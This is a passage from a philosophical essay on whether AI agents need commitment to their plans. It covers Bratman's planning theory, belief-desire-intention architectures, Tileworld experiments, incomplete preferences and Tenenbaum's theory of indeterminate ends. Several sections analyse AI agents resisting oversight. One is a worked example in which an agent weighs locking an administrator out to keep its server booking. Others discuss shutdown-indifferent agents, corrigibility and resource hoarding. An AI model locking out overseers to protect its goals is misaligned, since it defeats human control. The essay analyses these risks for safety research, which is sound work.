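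White solves the problem by changing what these reasons are reasons *for*. The value of seeing his friend is a reason to walk north in order to see her, not to walk north for some other purpose. Similarly, a nine o'clock meeting is a reason to reach the office just before nine. Arriving at eleven would not satisfy it, even though both times are before noon. If an end can be reached in several ways, there is a reason to take each useful step in each of them, as part of that way of reaching the end. Deciding to rotate the tiles creates no reasons, because there was no reason to rotate them in the first place. Intentions still matter, because they determine what an agent would be walking north *for*.

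This is a good answer to the bootstrapping objection, but it doesn't establish commitment. If two servers would do equally well, the agent has a reason to book either of them as part of a plan to use it, and Monday's decision gives it no further reason to choose the one it booked. White follows Bratman in holding that an intention narrows the options an agent considers, as long as it is not up for reconsideration. But this leaves open when the agent should reconsider the intention.

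Bratman's theory can accept all of this, because it treats an intention as a filter. The booking keeps other servers out of the agent's deliberation without adding weight to the one it chose. If something reopens the question, the agent compares the servers on their merits. Monday's decision can therefore affect what the agent does on Tuesday without giving the agent a new reason.

### Hedden's objection to requirements across time

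A more radical objection is that rationality never requires anything across time. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends two claims:

- *Synchronicity:* the attitudes an agent ought to have at a time don't depend directly on its attitudes at other times.
- *Impartiality:* its beliefs about its own attitudes at other times play the same role as its beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Hedden's article argues for these claims about belief. His later book, *Reasons without Persons*, extends them to rationality in general. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, takes them to be the book's central claims.

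Hedden gives the example of Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, whereas physicists at a conference can reasonably hold a dozen interpretations between them. This suggests that people must coordinate with themselves in a way they needn't with others. Hedden thinks the only difference is that the physicists at the conference have different evidence from one another. Frank has the same evidence all day, so he ought to have the same belief all day, and we can criticise him without comparing his beliefs at different times.

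Hedden also appeals to puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the traveller, but we only need to know what evidence each duplicate has to know what each ought to believe. The argument applies naturally to software, which people can copy and restart. If it extends to action, the agent on Tuesday should treat Monday's booking as it would a competent colleague's. The booking may be good evidence about which server to use, but it doesn't bind the agent.

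Hedden's point about Frank doesn't carry over easily to the choice of means. Frank is at fault because his evidence supports one belief throughout the day. When two servers are equally good, the agent could choose a different one each day, and examining the days separately would reveal no fault.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that we need at least one requirement that applies across time, a requirement to fill in the details of partial plans. If an agent decides to deliver a report in a week's time and never works out how, it has failed over the course of that week. Hedden could reply that means-end coherence already requires the agent to intend to book a server once it believes it must book one now or never. Abelard Podgorski's *A Reply to the Synchronist* argues instead that some rational norms govern processes and that Hedden's arguments do not affect these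 norms. Reasoning takes time, so a norm for reasoning could apply to more than a single moment. A defender of Hedden might answer that such norms matter only because following them tends to produce better attitudes at each moment.

Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, grants that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why an agent should keep to its plan in a particular case. He thinks self-governance explains the rest. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and who can't rank the two. If the young man decides to stay and later decides to fight, each decision reflects something he values, but Bratman thinks he governs his life over time less fully than he would by keeping to his first decision.

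Bratman supports this by comparing one person's plans with plans that people share. People who share a plan fit their own parts to one another's. Similarly, someone who follows through on a plan fits today's steps to an earlier decision and counts on their later self to do the same. Bratman also applies this idea to subordinate plans. A law student who switches from criminal law to tort law still intends to earn a law degree. If she has learned something that makes the switch sensible, sticking with criminal law would be stubbornness. If she hasn't, switching makes her somewhat less self-governing.

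By this standard, an agent that swaps one server for an equally good one for no reason also falls a little short. But its report may still be on time, and a program that produces sales reports may lack the reason people have to care about governing their own lives. So if competence is reliability in reaching one's ends, Bratman's appeal to self-governance doesn't show that competence requires commitment. The argument that it does has to rest on limited time and the need to coordinate.

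### Building the theory into software

Researchers call the design in the 1988 paper IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It is an early *belief-desire-intention architecture*, which represents an agent's intentions separately from its beliefs and desires. Bratman and colleagues designed it to handle changes in the world that happen while an agent is thinking. Designers of AI planning programs had typically assumed that nothing would change before the programs carried out their plans, and decision theory described agents as if they could compare all their options instantly.

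In IRMA, a *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to complete unfinished plans, while an *opportunity analyser* proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. All proposals go through a *filter*. One part blocks proposals that conflict with existing plans, using a quick test such as whether two activities overlap in time. The other part, the *override*, lets a conflicting proposal through if it meets certain conditions. *Deliberation* then weighs the proposals that remain and produces new intentions. If another server comes free on Tuesday, the filter will normally block a proposal to use it, because the agent already has a plan for processing the data. If the new server is ten times as fast, the override may let the proposal through so that deliberation can compare it with the existing plan.

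Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and *bold* when it carries on regardless. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display and brings a replacement picture tube, assuming the old one has burned out.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | It turns up the contrast, which is much cheaper. Caution pays. |
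| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but deciding takes more time than it is worth. Caution doesn't pay. |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | It replaces the tube as planned. Caution doesn't pay. |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | It would have kept its plan anyway. Boldness pays. |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | It misses a worthwhile improvement. Boldness doesn't pay. |
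| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would disrupt important work | No | It uses the worse tube and saves time. Boldness pays. |

In the last case, Rosie uses a tube that it would have rejected if it had compared the two, but this doesn't mean it is badly designed. No designer could build an override that was right every time. If an agent could tell in advance when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, it could make the change without deliberating. Designers can reduce one kind of mistake only by allowing more of another. Rosie should usually reconsider when tubes are expensive and it finds an alternative to replacing one, but it should usually ignore the spares when the available tubes are nearly identical.

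The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent may give up a goal. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), they treat an intention as a kind of persistent goal, which the agent pursues until it has achieved the goal, knows that it is impossible, or no longer finds it relevant. A *fanatically* committed agent gives up a goal only when it believes that it has achieved it or cannot achieve it (Rao and Georgeff, 1991, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*). With *relativized* commitment, the agent can also give up the goal when the reason for it no longer holds. That reason can be another goal, since agents can adopt intentions relative to their other intentions and beliefs (Cohen and Levesque, 1990, *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*).

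If the manager cancels the report, a fanatically committed agent will keep its server booking, because it has not yet used the server and still could. An agent whose intention to use the server is relative to the report will let the booking go. Only relativized commitment suits a subgoal, but even that may be too rigid. An agent that finds a better server could still use the original one, and the report still needs a server, so the agent will keep its booking unless its intention also depends on a belief that no better server is available. IRMA's override, by contrast, could make the agent reconsider.

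### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world that changes unpredictably, built to find out which reasoning strategies suit which environments. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes it as a grid on which a robot avoids obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. The robot earns points for each hole it fills, and new holes appear while it works.

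In one version the robot compares holes by their "likely value":

likely value = points for the hole ÷ (distance from robot to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles needed)

Suppose a hole worth 6 points is two steps from the robot and needs one tile, which is one step from the hole. Its likely value is 6 ÷ (2 + 2) = 1.5. A second hole is worth 12 points, but it is four steps from the robot and needs two tiles, which are one and three steps from the hole. Its likely value is 12 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6) = 1. The robot should therefore prefer the first hole.

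The override in Pollack and Ringuette's robot uses a cruder test. The robot reconsiders if a new hole is worth more points than the current one by more than a set threshold. If the robot is heading for the 6-point hole when the 12-point hole appears, a threshold of 5 makes it stop to compare them, and it then continues as before. With a threshold of 7, it continues without stopping.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a variant of the Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered at different intervals. As Cariani describes the experiments, cautious agents reconsidered at every clock tick, bold agents waited until they had finished their current task, and a third group reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks greater than one. When agents reconsidered, they deliberated from scratch about the options then available. Bold agents did better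 when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose an agent could earn 1 point in the time it takes to reconsider, and would gain 10 points by finding a better option. Reconsidering is then worthwhile only if the chance of finding one is above 10 percent. That chance is small if the agent has just checked and the world changes slowly, but higher if the world changes fast. The time spent reconsidering matters just as much. If the agent could earn only a hundredth of a point in that time, reconsidering would be worthwhile whenever the chance was above 0.1 percent, and the bold agents would lose most of their advantage.

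These early experiments therefore support commitment only where thinking uses a lot of resources relative to what the agent might gain from it. They also didn't test the kind of commitment Bratman has in mind, in which an agent reconsiders only when something relevant happens. The cautious agents reconsidered even when nothing had changed, and the bold agents carried on despite important changes.

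### Cariani's rule for reconsidering

Cariani proposed a rule for such an agent in 2024. He objects to fixed intervals because whether an agent should reconsider depends on what has changed, not just on how much time has passed. Pollack and Ringuette's comparison of points responds to changes, but it is too closely tied to one task. For example, a robot trying to reach a target score as soon as possible might do better to fill a small hole nearby. Comparing the overall desirability of the options would work for any task, but that is what deliberation does, so the agent would save no effort.

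Cariani's solution is to compare options on one feature at a time, using only features that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. He calls these features known determinants of desirability. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one such feature *i*,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is how well an option does on that feature, and τᵢ is the feature's threshold. The new option must also answer the same question as the current intention, such as which server to use.

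Suppose the agent's server is free for four hours on Thursday and the threshold for extra time is three hours. Another server that is free for nine hours offers five more, so the agent reconsiders, though it may still keep its booking if the other server turns out to be much slower. A server that is free for six hours offers only two more, so the agent doesn't look into it unless it is enough of an improvement in some other way.

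The rule gives designers a usable account of one kind of new consideration, the appearance of a better option. Like any override, it will sometimes make mistakes. An option that is slightly better in ten ways may not pass any of the thresholds, even if it is much better overall. The rule also only compares ways of answering a question, so the agent can't use it alone to determine when the question has stopped mattering. If the manager cancels the report, the agent needs something like Cohen and Levesque's relevance condition to give up the server. Cariani argues for the rule on general grounds and calls for simulations to compare it with the alternatives.

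### How far commitment extends

The argument from limited resources gets weaker as deliberation gets easier. Cariani quotes Pollack and Ringuette's own observation that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. But he doubts that computing power alone will make every kind of deliberation easy. Deciding when to change the subject of a conversation, or how to finish a half-written script, can involve too many possibilities to compare from scratch at every moment. Whether a capable AI agent needs commitments therefore depends on how hard its decisions are relative to its computing power, and a more capable agent may also take on harder decisions.

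The agent could probably compare the two servers every minute with little computation. It might still have good reason to keep its booking, because other people have made plans around the booking. That reason would remain even if the comparison took less computation, although an agent that recalculated could also take those people's plans into account.

Even when an agent needs commitments, they give it little reason to resist losing a subgoal. If an administrator gives Thursday's server slot to another team, the agent learns that it can't use the server then and drops its intention to do so. It still intends to deliver the report, so it has to find another way. It might try to get the slot back, but its earlier decision to use the slot gives it no additional reason to do so.

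A plan can even stop an agent from protecting a subgoal. Suppose the agent already intends to leave other people's access to the calendar alone. Locking out the administrator would conflict with that intention, so an IRMA-style filter would block the option before the agent weighed the option's advantages. This would work only if the designers set the override so that an approaching deadline didn't trigger it.

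## The view that an agent can recalculate and needs no commitment

An agent that recalculates can keep its server booking without treating the matter as settled, because the server may come out best every time it recalculates. Such an agent doesn't need the settled intentions that Bratman thinks long-term ends require, and this fits Hedden's view that rationality never requires anything across time. If recalculating agents stick to their means anyway, the prediction that AI agents will hold on to their subgoals doesn't depend on commitment.

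### Why the best plan stays best

Suppose that delivering the report is worth 100 points to the agent and failing is worth nothing. The agent can use means M, the company's server, which gives it a 0.8 chance of success but loses it 5 points in preparation, or means N, a smaller rented machine, which gives it a 0.7 chance and loses it 2 points. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the value of the end by each means' chance of success, subtracts the points it has yet to lose, and chooses the means with the larger result.

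| Situation | Value of M | Value of N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before starting | 80 − 5 = 75 | 70 − 2 = 68 | M |
| Tuesday, half of M's cost paid | 80 − 2.5 = 77.5 | 70 − 2 = 68 | M |
| Tuesday, N's chance has risen to 0.85 | 80 − 2.5 = 77.5 | 85 − 2 = 83 | N |

The agent continues with M on Tuesday because M now leads by 9.5 points instead of 7. The 2.5 points it has already spent on M are gone whatever it does next, so they no longer count against M. Bratman calls this a snowball effect. Monday's decision isn't part of the calculation.

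As the agent works on M, the effect raises the chance of success N needs for the agent to choose it. On Monday the agent would have chosen N if N's chance had been above 0.77. By Tuesday N needs a chance above 0.795, and once the agent has put in everything M requires, N needs more than 0.82. News that raised N's chance to 0.78 would therefore have changed the agent's choice on Monday but not on Tuesday. However long the agent has been working on M, it switches at once if N's chance rises to 0.85, so it is not committed to M, although an observer could easily mistake the rising threshold for commitment.

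That switch can be part of the agent's original plan. Suppose the agent knew on Monday that there was a 10 percent chance of N improving to 0.85 by Tuesday. If it sticks with M whatever happens, its plan is worth 75. If it starts on M and switches when N improves, it gets 75 nine times out of ten and 80.5 otherwise (83 minus the 2.5 wasted on M). The average is 75.55, so the flexible plan was better from the start, and an agent that switches on Tuesday is carrying it out.

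The same reasoning works for any plan that covers what to do after each piece of news. If a different course would be better after some piece of news, the agent could have improved its plan on Monday by including it. So whatever the best plan prescribes for Tuesday will still be best on Tuesday.

This argument assumes that the agent values outcomes in the same way throughout, which people often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes experiments in which people and other animals prefer a large, late reward to a small, early one, but switch when the small one is close. Suppose an agent values a reward by dividing its size by one plus the number of days it must wait. It values 50 points in five days at about 8.3 and 100 points in seven days at 12.5, so it prefers the larger reward. Five days later, it values the smaller reward at 50 and the larger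 at about 33, so it takes the smaller one although it has learned nothing new. An agent that reduced the value of rewards by a fixed percentage per day would never reverse its preference like this.

The argument also requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This assumption fails in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Bratman discusses. You will receive a large reward if you decide now to drink an unpleasant toxin later. You get the reward before it is time to drink, and you keep it even if you don't drink. Once it has the reward, a recalculating agent has no reason to drink. If it foresees this, it can't sincerely decide to drink, so it gets no reward.

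David Gauthier would test the plan differently, as Altner (2021) reports in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*. The agent should carry on with the plan if it can expect to do better that way than if it had never adopted the plan. By this test it should drink, because being rich and briefly ill is better than being neither. Bratman disagrees, because he expects the agent to regret drinking.

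More ordinary versions of the puzzle could easily come up for an AI agent. Another team might lend it a server only if they expect it to do some tedious cleanup afterwards, when it has nothing left to gain. If they can predict what it will do, an agent that can bind itself will get the server and a recalculating agent may not. This is an advantage of commitment, though the recalculating agent could often get the server too by agreeing to a penalty for leaving a mess.

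### Small news and costly thinking

A committed agent and a recalculating agent will both continue with M if nothing happens, and both will probably switch if N's chance jumps to 0.85. They can act differently after a smaller change. If N's chance rises to 0.8 on Tuesday, N is worth 78 and M is worth 77.5. The recalculating agent switches to gain half a point, but a committed agent that ignores improvements of less than three points stays with M.

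If comparing the options takes no time or computing power, the recalculating agent does slightly better. But suppose each comparison takes time and computing power worth 1 point. An agent that makes ten comparisons and then completes M ends up with 75 − 10 = 65 points, which is less than the 68 it could have expected from choosing N on Monday and never reconsidering.

A defender of recalculation can say that a competent agent would account for the time and effort that thinking takes, and so would compare its options less often. That is true, but such an agent would not reconsider a settled question until something suggested that it was worth reconsidering, which is very close to what Bratman recommends. The two views would then disagree only about why the agent should act this way.

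A recalculating agent may also protect its means. If an administrator tries to reassign the server on Tuesday, the agent would lose M and have to use N, which is worth 9.5 points less, so it has reason to give up as much as 9.5 points to keep its slot. Writing a message to the administrator might take a tenth of a point off the value of M. Locking the administrator out might carry a 15 percent risk that someone suspends the agent and the report never gets done, which would reduce the value of M to 0.85 × 80 − 2.5 = 65.5, less than the 68 it would get by switching to N. On these numbers the agent writes the message and doesn't lock the administrator out, but with a worse alternative or a smaller risk of suspension the same calculation would favour locking the administrator out.

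### Ties and incomparable options

An agent that recalculates can handle a tie between two options if it counts what it would lose by switching. Suppose M and N are each worth 75 and switching from one to the other loses 2 points. An agent that has started on M compares 75 with 73 and continues. If switching loses nothing, the agent may switch every morning without harm. The agent that wastes a few hours of preparation each day by moving between equally good servers is therefore not recalculating well, because it would have stayed put if it had counted those hours.

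This solution fails when the agent can't rank its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. For example, Kay has no preference between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course, and she still has none when a seventh day is added to the holiday. If the two had been equally good, the extra day would have made the holiday better than the course. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers doubt whether options are ever really incommensurable, but there is wide agreement that people often treat them as if they were, perhaps because measuring very different things on one scale is too much work.

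An agent with gaps of this kind can't be maximising a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this in an earlier article, *Why Not Subagents?*, with someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be equal too, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni. Economists and philosophers call such preferences *incomplete*.

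A penalty for switching makes the other option slightly worse, but that doesn't settle a choice between incommensurable options. Suppose the company's server keeps customers' data inside the company, the rented machine would produce a more accurate report, and the agent cannot weigh confidentiality against accuracy. It has booked the company's server. On Tuesday the rented machine becomes available, and the agent switches to it, losing 2 points. On Wednesday it switches back, losing another 2. It never moved to an option it considered worse than the one it was leaving, yet it ends up with the server it started with and 4 points fewer than if it had stayed.

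Broome raised this problem with the story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and when he reaches the foot of it he may just as reasonably turn back. But by then he has damaged Isaac's trust, so two choices that each seem defensible have led to a worse outcome than if he had stayed at home.

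Bratman, who credits Broome with the problem, calls this kind of switching *shuffling*. In his view, it frustrates self-governing people's end of governing themselves over time. A recalculating agent could have such an end too, and include it in its calculations. But the end would be only one more consideration in favour of staying, and Bratman grants that two options can remain non-comparable after we add a consideration in favour of one of them. Like a switching cost, a preference for steadfastness will therefore only sometimes be enough to keep the agent from switching.

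Broome's requirement of persistence doesn't forbid shuffling, since an agent can comply with it by reconsidering. Altner looks for something else in Broome's theory that would forbid it, using a version of Sartre's example in which a woman, Paula, keeps changing her mind between joining the resistance and caring for her mother. After a few rounds, Paula might notice how much time she is wasting and decide not to reconsider again. But then she would ignore the news if her mother became seriously ill. She could decide to reconsider only if something relevant happened, but she would need to know what counts as relevant, and she can't list every possibility in advance.

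Altner also rejects Luca Ferrero's proposal that an agent should reconsider only if it would now reach a different decision. When reasons don't settle the matter, Paula might decide differently every time she thought about it, so this proposal would let her keep shuffling. Altner proposes instead that an agent should reconsider in the light of new information if and only if that information would have changed its overall assessment when it first deliberated. If Paula had known that her mother was about to become very ill, she would have judged that she ought to stay, so she should reconsider when she learns of the illness, but not when she merely feels another pang of regret.

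This is one of the clearer accounts of what a new consideration is. It is also practical for designers, who could have an agent store the reasons for a decision along with the decision. But an agent that follows it is no longer purely recalculating, because what it should do on Wednesday depends on how it deliberated on Monday.

### Can an agent avoid the loss by looking back?

Shuffling matters for AI because of Omohundro's argument that others can exploit agents that don't maximise expected utility. If developers remove such weaknesses to make their systems more competent, advanced systems should end up maximising expected utility. An agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser only if its preferences are complete. If competent agents must have complete preferences, they will have no incomparable options to shuffle between, and recalculation will be enough to keep them on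 course.

But an agent could also avoid the loss while keeping its incomplete preferences, by following the rule that it never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. On Wednesday, the agent would remember that it could have kept the company's server without losing any points. Going back now would leave it with the same server but 4 points worse off, so the rule forbids it.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a precise rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent lists the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and picks any that was not strictly worse than another available plan at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a worse outcome than one it could have secured, as long as it knows what its choices will lead to. This holds even if the agent replans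 from scratch at every step.

Under uncertainty, Petersen's proof for agents that replan in this way assumes that the chances of events don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them, which is false in the toxin puzzle. Petersen doesn't need this assumption for agents that predict their own later choices and work backwards from them, or for *resolute* agents, which carry out the plan that looked best at the start even when they would now prefer to do something else.

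Does following this rule amount to commitment? It isn't strictly recalculation, because two agents with the same preferences, information and options on Wednesday might have to act differently depending on what each could have had on Tuesday. But the agent reconsiders what to do at every step and doesn't have to treat anything as settled. It also never has to take an option that it now considers worse, because the rule only selects among plans that are currently acceptable.

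How closely the rule resembles commitment in practice depends on when the options appear. If the rented machine first becomes available on Tuesday, the agent may move to it for no particular reason, which a committed agent would not do, but it can't move back. If both machines were available on Monday, the rule forbids even the first move, because booking the company's server and then switching is worse than booking the rented machine on Monday, which would not have lost the agent 2 points. So when an agent knows all its options from the start and switching loses points, the rule keeps it from shuffling as reliably as commitment would.

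The story of Abraham shows why someone might doubt that rationality requires this rule. Turning back at the foot of the mountain is worse than having stayed at home, so the rule forbids it. Going on to sacrifice Isaac isn't worse than any option Abraham had, so once he has set out, it is the only choice the rule allows. Following the rule keeps him from ending up with a worse outcome than he could have had, but it is hard to believe that a father who turns back is making a mistake. The rule is better supported as a way of avoiding waste than as a general account of how to choose.

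Petersen developed it to help with a problem in AI safety. Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents that have no preference between being shut down at one time and at another, so that they have no reason to use resources to stop someone from pressing the off switch. The proposal relies on incomplete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell had argued that agents with such preferences follow plans worse than others available to them, which would make them less capable. Petersen's results show that these agents can avoid following such plans.

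Another worry is that the rule might gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences. After turning down enough options, the agent might behave exactly like one with complete preferences and lose its indifference to the off switch. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it preferred hay all along. If no new options turn up, the gaps don't fill at all. For agents that meet options they had never thought of, Petersen proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can fill.

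Critics answer that an agent that picks a complete plan at the start and then follows it has filled all the gaps in its preferences at once. This seems right about its behaviour after the choice, but its preferences did not determine which plan it chose, and that may be what matters for the off switch. Critics also point out that an agent with complete preferences would probably be easier to build, since it would need no extra rule. That is a good reason to expect many capable agents to have complete preferences, but it does not show that competence requires them.

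### Are subgoals friendlier than final goals?

Most projects have many subgoals, and a recalculating agent has to keep them from interfering with each other. It could check every combination of actions against its final end, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten subgoals with five ways of achieving each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. It is usually easier to pursue each subgoal separately and observe some standing limits, such as not using up things the others need.

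These limits are the basis of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 argument that subgoals are "friendlier" than final goals. In their example, a chef who bakes a cake to help a restaurant succeed has to be more careful than a baker whose only goal is one cake. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so has reason not to waste ingredients or break tools that future dishes might need. Other chefs share the kitchen, so the chef should put the eggs back where the others will look for them or tell them where the eggs are.

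This reverses the usual lesson of instrumental convergence. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any dish. A chef who cared only about one cake might grab as much of them as possible at the start, while a chef who cares about the restaurant leaves them for others and may even clean an extra counter. Wentworth and Lorell propose an AI that has only goals like the second chef's and no final goal. It would avoid obstructing the subgoals shared by agents with many different ends. They hope that such an agent would be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it and wouldn't work against them.

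The obvious objection is that the chefs' restraint depends on their shared end. Any two agents that know they have the same end will want to avoid interfering with each other and to tell each other what they are doing, whether or not their immediate goals are subgoals. Without a shared end, an agent that pursues commonly useful things might turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and guard them from everyone else.

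Wentworth and Lorell's side replies that this confuses subgoals with the agents that pursue them. They see a subgoal as a problem to solve together with constraints that protect other subgoals. They hope that much the same constraints will apply across a wide range of final goals. If so, an agent could follow them without knowing anyone's final goal. It might still build batteries and robots on a large scale, but only where this didn't obstruct other plans, and it would leave them where others could easily use them.

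The reply describes what the agent would be like but doesn't explain why it would stay that way. The chef leaves the plates clean because dirty plates would hurt the restaurant, and can work this out again each morning. An agent without a shared end has no such calculation to repeat. Its designers would have to make it respect the constraints for their own sake, and the constraints would then function as a final end or a commitment. The constraints might also leave some agents unprotected. A chef's constraints keep a kitchen usable for other cooks but don't protect the cockroaches, which have aims of their own. Agents in conflict also often gain by obstructing each other's subgoals, as armies do when they destroy bridges.

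The argument is more convincing about agents that share an end with the people around them. An agent whose final end is the sales report simply loses 9.5 points when the administrator reassigns its server. If it wants the report only because it wants the company to do well, it also has to consider what the other team would do with the server. It may well find that the company gains from the change, and give up the slot without objecting.

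### Pursuing a subgoal as well as a final goal

Constraints of this kind might seem to make an agent less effective. An agent that wants servers for a report has to keep the report in mind, while one that wants servers for their own sake can concentrate on getting them. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis have argued that this focus makes agents better at acquiring resources, and that the most capable agents will therefore all value resources for their own sake.

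Yudkowsky replies in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* that the extra work is very small. He imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips. To do this it needs to control matter, which requires exploring space, which requires building probes. Many steps further down, it has to move a lever to lay rails for a cart carrying titanium. At each level it has to achieve the subgoal without spoiling the levels above. For instance, it wants only the kinds of control over matter that leave it able to make many paperclips.

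An agent that wanted only to hoard matter would need nearly all the same steps as the paperclip maker, and would have to keep them from interfering with each other in the same way. The paperclip maker has one more thing to check, at the top of its hierarchy of goals. Neither agent needs to think much about its final goal when choosing low-level steps, because the best way to lay rails hardly depends on what the titanium is for. The agent needs to check distant consequences only when it is considering very drastic options, such as building a second superintelligence that wants only to lay rails.

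Yudkowsky also points to chess programs. They play better when they judge each move by the chance of winning than they would if programmers built them from competing parts, one for protecting the queen and another for controlling the centre, each regardless of the rest of the game.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent would do better to keep track of its final end even if this took 5 percent more computation. The agent could avoid the extra computation by handing the job to a helper that valued resources for their own sake, but the helper would never give the resources back. This argument is persuasive about what an agent would choose to build, but less so about which agents would win a long and close competition for resources, where a 5 percent advantage could add up. Even then, the advantage would have to matter more than all the other differences between the competitors.

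If Yudkowsky is right, wanting a server only as a means won't reliably make an agent half-hearted about getting it. Until Friday, the agent may pursue and defend its slot about as effectively as an agent that collects servers. The two will act differently if a better way of producing the report turns up, or once the report has gone out and only the collector still wants the server.

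## The view that pursuing an end leaves latitude over means

An agent can work out which option is best only if its end is definite enough to rank the options, and many ends are not. Someone who wants to write a good book or stay fit usually hasn't decided how good the book must be, how fit is fit enough, or exactly when to do the work. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum builds a theory of instrumental rationality around such ends. On his view, an agent may switch between means or put them off, and is irrational only if it does too little over the whole period.

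Tenenbaum's theory starts from the intentional pursuit of an end, which takes time, whereas decision theory starts from an agent's preferences at a moment and Bratman's planning theory gives a central place to intentions. He summarises the theory in a symposium in the journal Philosophical Inquiries (2023), where five other philosophers criticise it. On his account, an agent pursuing an end must pursue means that are together sufficient for it, as someone making a cake makes the batter. An agent that realises it can't achieve all its ends must also give up or change at least one. He thinks these are the only basic principles of instrumental rationality.

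Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, identifies three ways an end can be indeterminate. Its content may be vague, the agent may not yet have ruled out every result it would find unacceptable, and the agent may not have settled how well it needs to succeed. "A sales report by Friday" is indeterminate in all three ways, so the agent has to settle the details as it goes along.

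### A book that takes 200 days

Suppose a writer has a year to finish a book that needs about 200 days of work. We can keep track of how much freedom she has left:

spare days = days left − working days still needed

On the first morning she has 365 days left and needs to work on 200 of them, so she has 165 to spare. A day of work reduces both the days left and the days needed by one, so the number of spare days stays the same. A day off reduces it by one. If she works on 60 of the first 100 days, she has 265 days left, needs 140 of them and has 125 to spare. She could take today off, as she could have on any earlier day, but if she takes every day off, she will not write the book.

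If the book needed exactly 200 days and the year's end were a firm deadline, her 166th day off would make it impossible to finish. Most projects are less exact. A book written in 199 days would be nearly as good, and the publisher would probably wait another day. Tenenbaum therefore thinks there may be no particular day off that ruins the book. The writer can act rationally each day and still act irrationally over the year.

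So she can't simply do what she most prefers each morning. One day's work is very unlikely to decide whether the book succeeds, so on most mornings she may prefer to go out. On Tenenbaum's theory, she is permitted to work anyway, and she must use this permission often enough.

A decision theorist might answer that there must be a best day to stop taking time off, even if the writer can't tell which it is. Tenenbaum replies with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, in which a woman wears a device that gives her electric shocks. Each time she turns it up by one setting, she receives $100,000 and can barely feel the difference, but she can never turn it down again. Every step seems worth taking, yet at the highest settings she would be in agony and would gladly return all the money.

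According to decision theory, there is a last setting at which she may stop, and going past it is a mistake. Tenenbaum imagines that she has never worn the device but has back pain exactly as bad as the pain at that setting. Someone makes her a single offer of $100,000 to make the pain imperceptibly worse. Accepting seems reasonable, so he denies that taking the money becomes irrational at an exact setting. In his view, she goes wrong only if she ends up with too much pain for the life she wants.

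This is persuasive about people, who rarely have exact views on how much pain a sum of money is worth. But designers could build an agent that assigns a number to every combination of pain and money, which would give it a best setting or several tied for best. Tenenbaum answers that a theory of instrumental rationality shouldn't dictate what agents care about, so it must allow for ends without such numbers. That is a good reason not to call the writer irrational for having a vague end, but it doesn't show that artificial agents will have vague ends.

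### Why the theory requires no particular means

Under Tenenbaum's principle, an agent is irrational if it knowingly fails to pursue *some* sufficient means to an end it is pursuing. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, illustrates why the word "some" matters. A donor can give to a charity by posting a cheque or by putting cash in a box. If he intends to post the cheque, he isn't irrational for not intending to use the box. Similarly, an agent that could deliver its report with either of two servers must use one of them, but the principle doesn't favour the one it booked first.

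Bratman would say that the booking expresses an intention about Thursday, and that the agent needs a reason to reconsider it. Tenenbaum denies that intentions about the future have special norms of stability. Someone who intends to paint a fence could start early by painting the first yard, the first foot or the first inch, and Tenenbaum treats merely forming the intention as the limiting case of an early start. On this view, the painter is already pursuing the end, with a gap before any painting is done.

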